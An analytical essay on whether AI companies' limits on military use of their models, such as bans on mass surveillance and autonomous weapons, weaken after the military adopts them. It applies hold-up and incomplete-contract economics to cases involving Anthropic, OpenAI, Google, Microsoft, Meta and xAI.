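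OpenAI says the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and that it turned the request down. In its post on the agreement, OpenAI also promises not to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. But a vendor with full discretion over its safety stack is also free to weaken it, so a technical control still depends partly on the vendor's promise to keep it.

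### Whether a vendor can see a breach

After the missile strike on the girls' school in Minab, Dario Amodei could not say whether the military had used Claude in it, and no public evidence shows that it had. He still thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty International USA reports that he ruled out a violation of the red lines whether or not Claude was used, because "a human made that final call".

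The Next Web rightly objects that Amodei can't know whether the military followed the principle if he doesn't know how it used the model. Amodei may well be right, since officers are supposed to approve every target in Maven, but he would be relying on the military's description of its own procedures, with no records of his own to check it against. Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its autonomous weapons rule from its own data, in this strike or any other.

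Congress also had trouble getting information about the strike. The Pentagon still had not finished its investigation in June. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the findings.

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit shows what a vendor can do when it learns of a breach. Israel's defense ministry rented storage and AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In May 2025, after employees complained about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review by its own staff and an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds that other companies supported.

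On August 6 The Guardian, citing several people, reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone call recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this, so it hired a law firm to conduct a second review. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

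The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not read the customer's data, which Microsoft had promised to keep private. In those records they found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because the data was on its own servers. It could cut off the unit and keep providing the ministry with cybersecurity. Anthropic had no such control over the copy of Claude on the department's classified network. But even Microsoft found the problem only after a newspaper pointed it out, although its first review had covered the same customer three months earlier. A vendor's statement that it has found no evidence of misuse is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

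The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance either. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that the unit, Unit 8200, quickly moved its data off Microsoft's servers after the first story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. The people whose calls were in the archive may therefore have gained nothing, even though Microsoft stopped hosting material it had promised not to host.

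A US vendor with models on a classified network would be less likely to get this kind of help from the press, because the Guardian's sources would have to risk prosecution for disclosing American secrets. Cloud companies may still see an unusual rise in storage or computing in their billing records, and OpenAI could in principle detect misuse with its own classifiers. Whether it has the right to act on what it finds may depend on the redacted "System Oversight" section of its contract.

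## Why a promise may weaken after adoption

A vendor can sign a contract that strictly limits surveillance and find two years later that the limit prevents very little of it, even though nobody has broken the contract. The fifth premise is that this becomes more likely after adoption, once the military relies on the model for routine work. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, with examples such as printing presses and coal mines, and their work supports part of the premise. But it also implies that a vendor's bargaining position is strongest just after adoption, so the limit should weaken later than the premise suggests.

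### What counts as erosion

Erosion is the weakening of an adopted safeguard through amendment, reinterpretation, non-enforcement or removal. It can allow a use that the safeguard would once have stopped.

An open breach differs from erosion because the rule stays the same even though someone breaks it. When Microsoft found evidence that an Israeli military unit had misused its cloud, it cut off some services, and its terms were no weaker afterward. If it had found the same evidence and done nothing, its terms would have eroded through non-enforcement.

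A vendor may also loosen a limit because the evidence has changed. Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are unreliable. If good tests showed that a model hit the wrong target less often than a human crew, the company would have a sound reason to revise the limit. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the vendor was following the evidence or giving in to a customer. The vendor's reason is more believable if it said beforehand what evidence would lead it to loosen the limit, and if its tests sometimes lead it to tighten one.

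Some promises never covered the use that people later complain about. When Google worked on Project Maven, its executive Diane Greene assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, according to a staff letter that Trope quotes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Both assurances would have remained true even if Maven had helped an officer choose a truck to bomb, though employees who thought she meant Google would stay out of targeting might have felt betrayed.

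### Bargaining after the investment

In 1934 the Fisher brothers threatened to leave General Motors together, and William du Pont called the threat "almost a hold up". *The holdup game* (2020) credits the economist Victor Goldberg with reviving the term in 1976. Goldberg pointed out that a firm can choose among several suppliers before it decides where to build a plant. Once it has built the plant, its supplier faces less competition and can demand better terms.

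*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard account of why a promise may weaken after adoption. In its example, a press owner installs a printing press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the owner's costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rate to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching customers. The publisher can therefore take up to $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on.

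The press owner can also pressure the publisher into better terms, for example by inventing a breakdown when no other press is available. Even a contract that a court would enforce may not prevent this, because a newspaper can't stop printing while it waits for a judgment.

The Department of Defense and its AI vendor both make investments that would be worth much less with another partner. The department pays for security reviews and integration, and its staff build their work around one model. The vendor trains a special version of the model, goes through months of vetting and assigns engineers to military work. These investments give each side leverage over the other, which the vendor can use to keep a limit on the model's use and the department can use to remove it. The outcome depends largely on which side can replace the other sooner.

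#### What the contract leaves out

The economist Oliver Williamson connected hold-up to gaps in contracts. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's (2016) summary, he argued that a company may be willing to make such an investment only if it owns both sides of the relationship, because otherwise its partner can exploit anything the contract does not cover.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract, but they can't foresee every impurity that might matter. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can deliver cheap, ashy coal and demand a high price to switch. Hart uses the term "residual control right" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In his theory, this right belongs to whoever owns the asset, in this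 case the mine's owner.

AI contracts probably leave more unsettled than coal contracts do, because the product changes every few months. A model that can only summarize reports when the contract is signed might be able to direct drones in a later version. The department would need the vendor's permission for that use if the contract lists only specific permitted uses, but could decide for itself if the contract allows any lawful use. Hegseth's standard clause therefore gives the department something close to the residual control right over use, including uses of future abilities. The vendor still owns the model and decides how to train the next one.

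Hart's power plant could protect itself by locating between several mines, which would raise its transport costs, or by buying the mine. The department's eight agreements resemble the first solution. The department has also sought some of the control that ownership would bring. In August 2025 it published a guide for its contracting officers on securing the intellectual property rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, without the original developer if necessary. Trope traces this effort to the department's experience with aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, where it lacked the technical data rights it needed to change its maintenance plans.

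But owning the asset may not be enough. Hart points out that buying a coal mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because she can demand a huge raise for changing the coal it produces. The researchers at a frontier AI company are probably much harder to replace than a typical mine manager.

The theory has critics, and Hart himself has moved away from it, a change VoxEU attributes to an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they argued that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to agree on a procedure for handling them, provided they can predict what each side would gain or lose. For instance, a vendor and the department could agree on an arbitrator for new uses. The public can't tell whether they have done so, because most of the contract terms are secret.

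### A vendor's leverage over time

Contracts with gaps can still work as long as each side would lose more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, calls this the "self-enforcing range" and argues that hold-ups happen when market conditions change enough to push the relationship outside it.

The table shows how this could happen to a vendor's limit, using invented figures in millions of dollars. A vendor keeps the limit if it values the limit more than the business it would lose by refusing to drop it. The limit's value includes the staff and customers the vendor would lose by giving in, and the amount its leaders would sacrifice on principle. The government tolerates the limit if replacing the vendor would cost more than living with the limit. The vendor's leverage is the difference between those two costs.

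| Stage | Value of the limit to the vendor | Vendor's business at risk | Government's cost of living with the limit | Government's cost of replacing the vendor | Vendor's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 600 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Just after adoption | 600 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| One rival approved | 600 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Several rivals approved | 600 | 1,500 | 200 | 100 | -100 |

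At signing, the limit costs the government little because few officials have plans for the forbidden use. After adoption they want that use, but switching vendors would cost the government $800 million, while the limit costs it $200 million, so the vendor's leverage is at its peak. That leverage falls as the government approves rivals. By the last stage, the government would save $100 million by switching, which makes its threat to leave believable. The vendor gives in because it would otherwise lose $1.5 billion of business to protect a limit it values at $600 million.

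If only $500 million of business were at risk in the last stage, the vendor would refuse and the government would replace it. The vendor would have kept its promise, but the promise would no longer restrain the military. To win a concession, the government needs both a usable substitute and a penalty larger than the value the vendor places on the limit.

#### How the example compares with Anthropic's case

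Replacing Claude became easier in 2026. Valinsky noted in May that signing so many of Anthropic's competitors could give the Trump administration leverage. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the remaining workflows may have been harder to move. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees had kept using Claude, including the powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute, according to MyJoyOnline.

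The possible penalty also grew well beyond the original contract. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so losing them as customers would hardly hurt the company by itself. But Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government's view of the company could affect commercial customers and partners. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions.

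There is no good evidence that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic for its red lines, but the episode shows that a government can interrupt the 99% of a vendor's revenue that comes from other customers. A vendor therefore has more to lose as its commercial business grows. Officials can also offer rewards. In late April, Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up", which suggested that he might reverse the blacklisting, according to The Indian Express's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026).

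The timing fits the example less well, because Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February, when Claude was still the only frontier model on the classified networks. A government that followed the table would have waited until Anthropic's rivals were ready. Hegseth may have underestimated the disruption, or accepted it to show other vendors that he was serious. The six-month transition also reduced the disruption, because the department could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements.

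The hold-up explanation would look weak if vendors loosened their limits equally often whether or not the department could replace them, or if the department kept renewing contracts with strict vendors despite having good substitutes.

### A rival with looser terms

A vendor may weaken a limit even if nobody threatens to punish it. If it expects, as Altman did, that a competitor will do whatever the department wants, it may conclude that its own limit protects nobody, because the department will use the competitor's model for the forbidden work.

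This reasoning assumes that the competitor can do the work equally well. But a worse model may make the forbidden use slower, more expensive or impractical. A public refusal may also alert Congress. The reasoning is strongest when several companies have similar models and want the contract. In 2019, after Google had decided not to continue with Maven, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit said that 60 companies had applied for the unit's latest AI project.

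#### Eight vendors and one limit

A buyer with several vendors needs only one of them to drop a limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight vendors start with the same limit and each has an 80% chance of keeping it, whatever the others do. The chance that all eight keep it is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The buyer therefore has about an 83% chance of finding at least one vendor that dropped the limit, even though more than six of the eight would keep it on average.

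The eight companies on the department's list don't match this example exactly, because some mainly supply computing power and the military could retrain Nvidia's open-weight models itself. If only the three established frontier developers matter (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX), the chance that all of them keep the limit is about 51%. But if any of the three never had the limit, the chance is zero.

The assumption that vendors decide independently is also doubtful. They all received the same demand for "any lawful use" and saw what happened to Anthropic. They also face the same appeals court ruling. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that ruling exposes federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models to legal risk, even though Anthropic won its other case.

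Suppose that half the time the government applies no pressure, and every vendor keeps the limit. The other half of the time it applies pressure, and each vendor has a 60% chance of keeping the limit. Each vendor's average is still 80%, but the chance that all eight keep the limit rises from 17% to about 51%. Most of that increase comes from the times when there is no pressure. Under pressure, the chance that all eight keep the limit is less than 2%.

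Vendors also influence one another directly. Once one gives in, the others have less reason to refuse, because the military can already get what it wants. But a company that refuses publicly may make it easier for others to do the same. If one vendor had an 80% chance of keeping the limit and the other seven copied it, the chance that all eight kept the limit would also be 80%.

Using several vendors protects the military's supply of AI but weakens the limits those vendors set. To the department, a vendor's refusal to do a particular kind of work is just another supply failure. Each vendor it adds in case another withdraws is also one more that might agree to do the work others refuse. A rule that applied to every vendor, or to the department itself, would avoid this conflict, because the department could then have eight suppliers without being able to choose the one with the loosest terms.

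If competition mattered less than this suggests, strict vendors would keep their terms even when they lost military work to less strict rivals, and other vendors would keep their limits too. Anthropic has lost military work and kept its red lines, but one company's case isn't enough to predict how the others will behave.

### Growth by small amendments

The Google employees did not find Greene's assurance comforting. They argued that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". They worried that Google would make a limited promise about a technology that the military could later use more widely.

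Suppose a vendor agrees to supply a model that summarizes intelligence reports. An amendment lets the model list the buildings mentioned in those reports. Later amendments let it rank the buildings as targets, match each one to a weapon, and approve a strike on unmanned equipment if an officer doesn't respond within a minute. Few vendors would have accepted that final amendment at the start. But whoever reviews it will probably compare it with what the model did last month, and the change will look small. If a reviewer accepts any amendment that adds no more than 10% to the current risk, ten amendments can multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

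The rules for ordinary federal contracts make it harder for a vendor to resist changes. The government can order some changes without the vendor's consent, as Tillipman notes, and the vendor must usually keep working while it disputes them. Officials also assess a vendor's performance at least once a year and consult those assessments when awarding new contracts, according to Trope. A vendor that stops work over one of these changes could breach its contract and hurt its chances of winning another. Other transaction agreements don't have to include these rules, but a vendor that hopes for a follow-on contract still has a reason to avoid a dispute.

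Maven's scope has grown from sorting drone video to ranking the weapons that could strike a target. This isn't clear evidence that a promise has weakened, because Greene's assurance didn't cover target selection and officers still order the strikes. OpenAI and the department have also amended their agreement several times, but the government redacted much of the text.

One way to test this explanation is to count how many amendments added restrictions and how many removed them. If the numbers were similar, there would be no steady drift toward looser terms. At least one amendment, OpenAI's March 2026 change on surveillance, added a restriction.

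### Reinterpretation by the party that benefits

A limit can also weaken while its text stays the same. Tillipman points out that a vendor and the government may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but that their agreement lasts only until the government changes its interpretation.

Suppose an intelligence office wants to search a database and isn't sure whether a vendor's terms allow it. The office asks the department's lawyers. They hear from colleagues who need the results, but not from the vendor, which doesn't know that anyone has asked. The lawyers may be honest, but the office can keep asking different ones. If each lawyer has an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline search, an office that consults three has about a 66% chance of getting at least one approval. The next office can then cite that approval as precedent.

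The vendor may also benefit from a loose interpretation, because it can keep the contract while leaving the red line on its website. The people the limit was supposed to protect have no part in the discussion. So it isn't enough to ask whether the vendor and the department agree that everyone is following the contract.

This explanation would be less plausible if government lawyers regularly cited a vendor's terms to block uses that officials wanted. Lawyers do sometimes resist, as Justice Department officials did when they threatened to resign over surveillance after the September 11 attacks. But their advice on classified work is usually secret, so outsiders will have trouble finding out how often they resist.

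### What can keep a promise in place

Employees can also hold up a company, as the Fisher brothers did. More than 3,000 Google employees signed the letter against Maven. Management refused to cancel the contract but, because of the protest, didn't seek follow-on work on the project. Google still won other defense and intelligence contracts over the next three years, including part of a large CIA cloud contract. Employees will also have less influence if AI takes over more of the research that makes them hard to replace.

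Customers helped change OpenAI's agreement. After the company announced it, a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Within days, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash, not to any formal legal review. This episode is good evidence that public pressure can strengthen a promise, but it happened when the deal was new and people were paying attention, while the fifth premise is about what happens later.

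Klein and colleagues argue that companies often keep their promises because they would lose future business by breaking them, even when going to court would be too slow or expensive. This pressure works only if customers find out about a broken promise. ChatGPT's users can react to an announcement or a leak, but they can't see how the military uses the model on a classified network.

The government also has a reputation to protect. Klein and colleagues point out that companies invest less in anything specific to one partner if they expect that partner to exploit them. Vendors may therefore spend less on military versions of their models if they expect the department to punish them for insisting on agreed terms. That could eventually hurt the department, though probably too late to preserve the first vendor's limit.

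Conviction can lead a company to keep a limit even when it loses business by doing so. When Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on its two red lines. It has kept them, despite the business it says it lost. Its leaders may also have calculated that they would lose even more by giving in, because staff and customers would leave. Since November the company has had public shareholders, who may value the limits less than its founders do.

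The military has its own reasons to keep some limits. Commanders don't want a weapon that fires on friendly troops. The Indian Express reported that Pentagon staff were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. A vendor that restricts autonomous weapons because they are unreliable may therefore find allies among the people who would have to use them. It is less likely to find allies for a limit on surveillance, because a model that profiles Americans accurately works as intended for a buyer who wants those profiles.

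## What has happened to vendors' promises so far

At least ten times, an AI vendor has publicly changed, enforced or defended its position on military use. If the fifth premise is right, limits should weaken mostly after a military comes to rely on the vendor. Vendors loosened a limit in six of the ten cases, but only one of those, Anthropic's concession in 2025, clearly came after a military had adopted the vendor's AI.

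| Vendor and date | Earlier position | What the vendor did | Before or after adoption | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | No published limit on military AI | Declined to renew its Project Maven contract, then ruled out AI for weapons | Before | A "deep responsibility" to get AI right | Tighter |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" use, no weapons development | Dropped the first ban, kept one on weapons | Before | Clearer rules, and room for national security work | Looser |
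| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | Before | The interests of the US and its allies | Looser |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed both limits | Before | Changing technology and global competition | Looser |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Cut off some services to an Israeli unit | After | A breach of its terms | Unchanged |
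| Anthropic, fall 2025 | A government usage policy with many restrictions | Dropped all but two | After | The department's demand for "all lawful uses" | Looser |
| xAI, by February 2026 | No known public limit on military use | Accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions in the model | At the start | None known | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Refused to drop either limit | After | Unreliable models and outdated law | Unchanged |
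| OpenAI, March 2026 | A days-old contract with weak wording on surveillance | Added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans | Before, on classified networks | To make its principles clear | Tighter |
| Google, April 2026 | Control over its own safety filters | Agreed to adjust them at the government's request | After on unclassified networks, before on classified ones | It "proudly" works with the US military | Looser |

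### Limits that fell before adoption

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." That day the company rewrote the page without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new version still had a rule not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned war.

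OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember. He wouldn't say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Within days he gave a more informative reason, that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work. Army Technology quotes the company as saying that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy didn't make clear whether this was allowed.

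That would justify an exception for defensive software, which OpenAI could have written in one sentence, but it doesn't explain why the company deleted the whole ban. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted that the narrower rule could let OpenAI sell to the lucrative defense market.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract 17 months later, in June 2025. Sunk investment can't explain the change, because neither side had yet built much around the other. There is also no good evidence that a rival was about to take the work. OpenAI probably just wanted a customer that its rules excluded, and we don't need any of the mechanisms in the fifth premise to explain that.

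OpenAI's ban may not have kept the military from using its models. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report that the Pentagon experimented with the models in 2023 through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said its own terms governed the service. The experiments did not amount to adoption, but they suggest that a partner can open a large gap in a vendor's ban by reselling the model under different rules.

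Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defense and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, arguing that American open models should do better than Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta could do very little about that, because it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Competition between countries seems to explain Meta's change better than competition between vendors does.

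#### Google's principles before and after

Google's 2018 AI principles were narrower than people often remember. They ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, but they ruled out surveillance only if it violated "internationally accepted norms". Google also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, for example, describes a broader pledge never to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

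The wording of Google's principles left room for argument. A Google lawyer could have said that the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini is to answer questions, even if an officer uses it to choose targets. But the principles did have some effect. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, credits them with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

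On February 4, 2025, Google removed the section on applications it would not pursue. In the new text, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead a global competition to develop it.

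According to Turner, Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote that announcement as head of Google DeepMind, later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". This is partly right, because both versions have Google weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018, however, Google applied that test to technologies that might cause overall harm, and separately listed weapons and surveillance as things it would not build whatever the benefits. The revision removed those exclusions. Hassabis's claim is a fairly clear example of reinterpretation, but he made it after Google had deleted the text.

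Google made the revision five months before its agreement with the Pentagon and ten months before the GenAI.mil portal launched. It already had other defense contracts, but the military did not yet rely on Gemini.

OpenAI, Meta and Google therefore all relaxed their rules earlier than the fifth premise predicts. This suggests that the prospect of military sales can be enough to weaken a promise, even when neither side depends on the other.

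### What changed after adoption

Anthropic provides the clearest test of whether vendors' promises last. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the company's petition for a rehearing, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That fall Anthropic gave up everything in the policy except its two red lines.

This fits poorly with the hold-up theory. Claude was then the only frontier model on the classified networks, so Anthropic should have been in its strongest bargaining position, yet it gave up most of its terms. Perhaps it didn't value them much. Some restrictions that make sense for the public make little sense for an army, and Anthropic may have agreed. It also stood to gain a place on GenAI.mil, which was the subject of the talks. Growth of scope seems to explain this best, because the department wanted to extend Claude to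 a new system and used the occasion to reopen the terms.

The theory better explains the two limits that Anthropic kept. It predicts that a vendor will refuse to give up a limit it values more than the business at risk. Anthropic refused, and was excluded from military work as a result. Its stated red lines did not change, although a count of all its restrictions would show that it loosened its policy a great deal.

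#### Google's classified agreement

Google's 2026 agreement came in stages. GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025. Google added AI agents for the department's unclassified work in March, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and signed the agreement for classified networks on April 27. Google described that agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. Google had removed the relevant promise before the first stage, although the arrangement itself appears to have grown by small amendments.

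Google's April agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". Google has not published it, and the known wording comes from a report in The Information. The agreement says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". It also denies Google any right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told The Information that "should not" has no legal force, so the department would not breach the contract by using the AI for these purposes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

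Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock interprets this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full control of its filters. Bullock cautioned that the public has seen only a small part of OpenAI's contract, and that other clauses might undermine the company's assurances.

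Competition is the most plausible reason Google accepted the terms. By April, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar wording, so Google could point out that it was not alone. It had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Turner had warned managers in a memo that Google would probably give in, partly because of its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. The managers told him the leadership would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon even if Google had refused.

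There is more direct evidence of this reasoning at OpenAI. Before the company joined GenAI.mil, some employees argued that it should supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage, according to one person cited in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). This was an argument for taking the contract, not quite for weakening a limit, but the Pentagon would accept OpenAI only on the Pentagon's terms.

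Albergotti also reports that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" for the unclassified portal and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause but offered the ordinary ChatGPT, with its usual guardrails. The clause therefore doesn't fully determine what a vendor gives up. xAI had apparently made no promises that could erode, and its main effect may have been on its rivals.

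### Limits that held or became stricter

OpenAI's March 2026 amendment is the best example of a vendor tightening a military contract. Three days after signing, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, saying it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". By then, critics had found the gap in the original wording, and leaks had made the company look worse. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted the Pentagon one day after it gave Anthropic its ultimatum. OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework within 24 hours.

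Whether OpenAI's rules became stricter depends on the starting date. In 2023 its policy prohibited all military use, and in January 2024 it narrowed that ban to weapons. The published part of the 2026 contract allows all lawful purposes and restricts autonomous weapons only where existing rules already do. The March amendment strengthened three-day-old terms on surveillance but did not reverse the loosening of the weapons rules since 2023.

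Altman's stated principle was also looser than Anthropic's. He called for human "responsibility" for the use of force, while Anthropic wanted human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that an army can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired, whereas oversight suggests that someone can still stop the weapon.

Microsoft kept its ban on mass surveillance and enforced it against the Israeli unit long after the unit had come to rely on Microsoft's cloud. This is the strongest counterexample to the premise, although Microsoft acted only after a newspaper reported the violation.

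Google may have kept a limit too. Turner writes that in 2026 the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. He takes this as a sign that the review can stop some projects. But he thinks the review can't work for the classified agreement, because reviewers would have to assess uses they won't be told about. If he is right, a vendor's limits will last longer when it can refuse a specific project than when it sells a general model without knowing how it will be used.

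### Employees and customers in 2018 and 2026

Google won its Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) revealed the work in March 2018. Employees then wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to the text of the letter in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

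*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter and a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. In April, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, promised staff that the company would take on no more such work until it had ethical principles (Fortune, 2018). On June 1 she told them that Google would let the contract end in March 2019.

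The employees won a large concession. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Accounts differ on what else Greene conceded. The Intercept's sources said that Google had made no commitment to avoid other military AI contracts, but a staff email in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes her as saying that Google would "not pursue similar DoD contracts". The principles that followed were closer to The Intercept's account and fell well short of the ban on warfare technology that the employees had requested.

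Similar methods achieved much less at Google in 2026. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject all classified work because Google would have no way to know how the military was using its models. Google signed an agreement for classified work the same day. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, even though the company had grown much larger since then.

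A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't even know about the deal. Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked losing a contract, but by 2026 the government had shown that it might try to cut a company off from its other customers.

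Turner reasoned that Google could ignore 100 departing engineers but not its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. He organized a petition to Dean, which drew about 250 signatures. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that could advise on contracts, delay them by up to ten days and tell staff in a yearly report when executives had overruled it. Hassabis passed the proposal to policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment.

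Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. He stayed at Google after the April agreement, and Turner infers that he never threatened to leave over it. The inference is weak, since Google might have signed the agreement even if he had. Dean left in August to start a company, and nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon. Collins reported in June that a director, René Mayrhofer, was resigning over the military contracts (*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). By August, several other employees had publicly given the same reason for leaving, according to Axios (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

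More researchers left Google DeepMind in October. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* names Andreas Kirsch, who thought the company's oversight was too weak for classified settings, and Sofia Liguori, who said the military work made her ashamed. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts. There is no sign that the resignations changed the terms of the deals.

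In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven after the 2018 protest. The protest's organizers probably didn't foresee this effect. The brief that Dean and other employees signed added to the officials' doubts. Staff pressure can therefore make a vendor look unreliable to the military, which may slow adoption for a while even if it doesn't change the contract.

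#### Why OpenAI moved and Google didn't

OpenAI amended its contract within three days. Tillipman credits the change to a staff letter and a user boycott. Only about 70 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*.

Far more people signed at Google than at OpenAI, so the number of signatures can't explain the difference. OpenAI announced its deal itself, hours after the government punished a popular rival, and its users could cancel a subscription in a minute. Google never clearly told its staff about its agreement, and by late April the wording was no longer news. Google's AI also comes bundled with search, email and phones, which are harder to give up in protest.

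The two groups of protesters also made different demands. Google's employees asked the company to refuse classified work, while OpenAI only had to add two sentences to a contract that it kept. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the new wording but argued that the public should not have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety. On this evidence, a backlash can improve the wording of a vendor's contract, but nobody stopped a contract in 2026.

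### A study of other voluntary commitments

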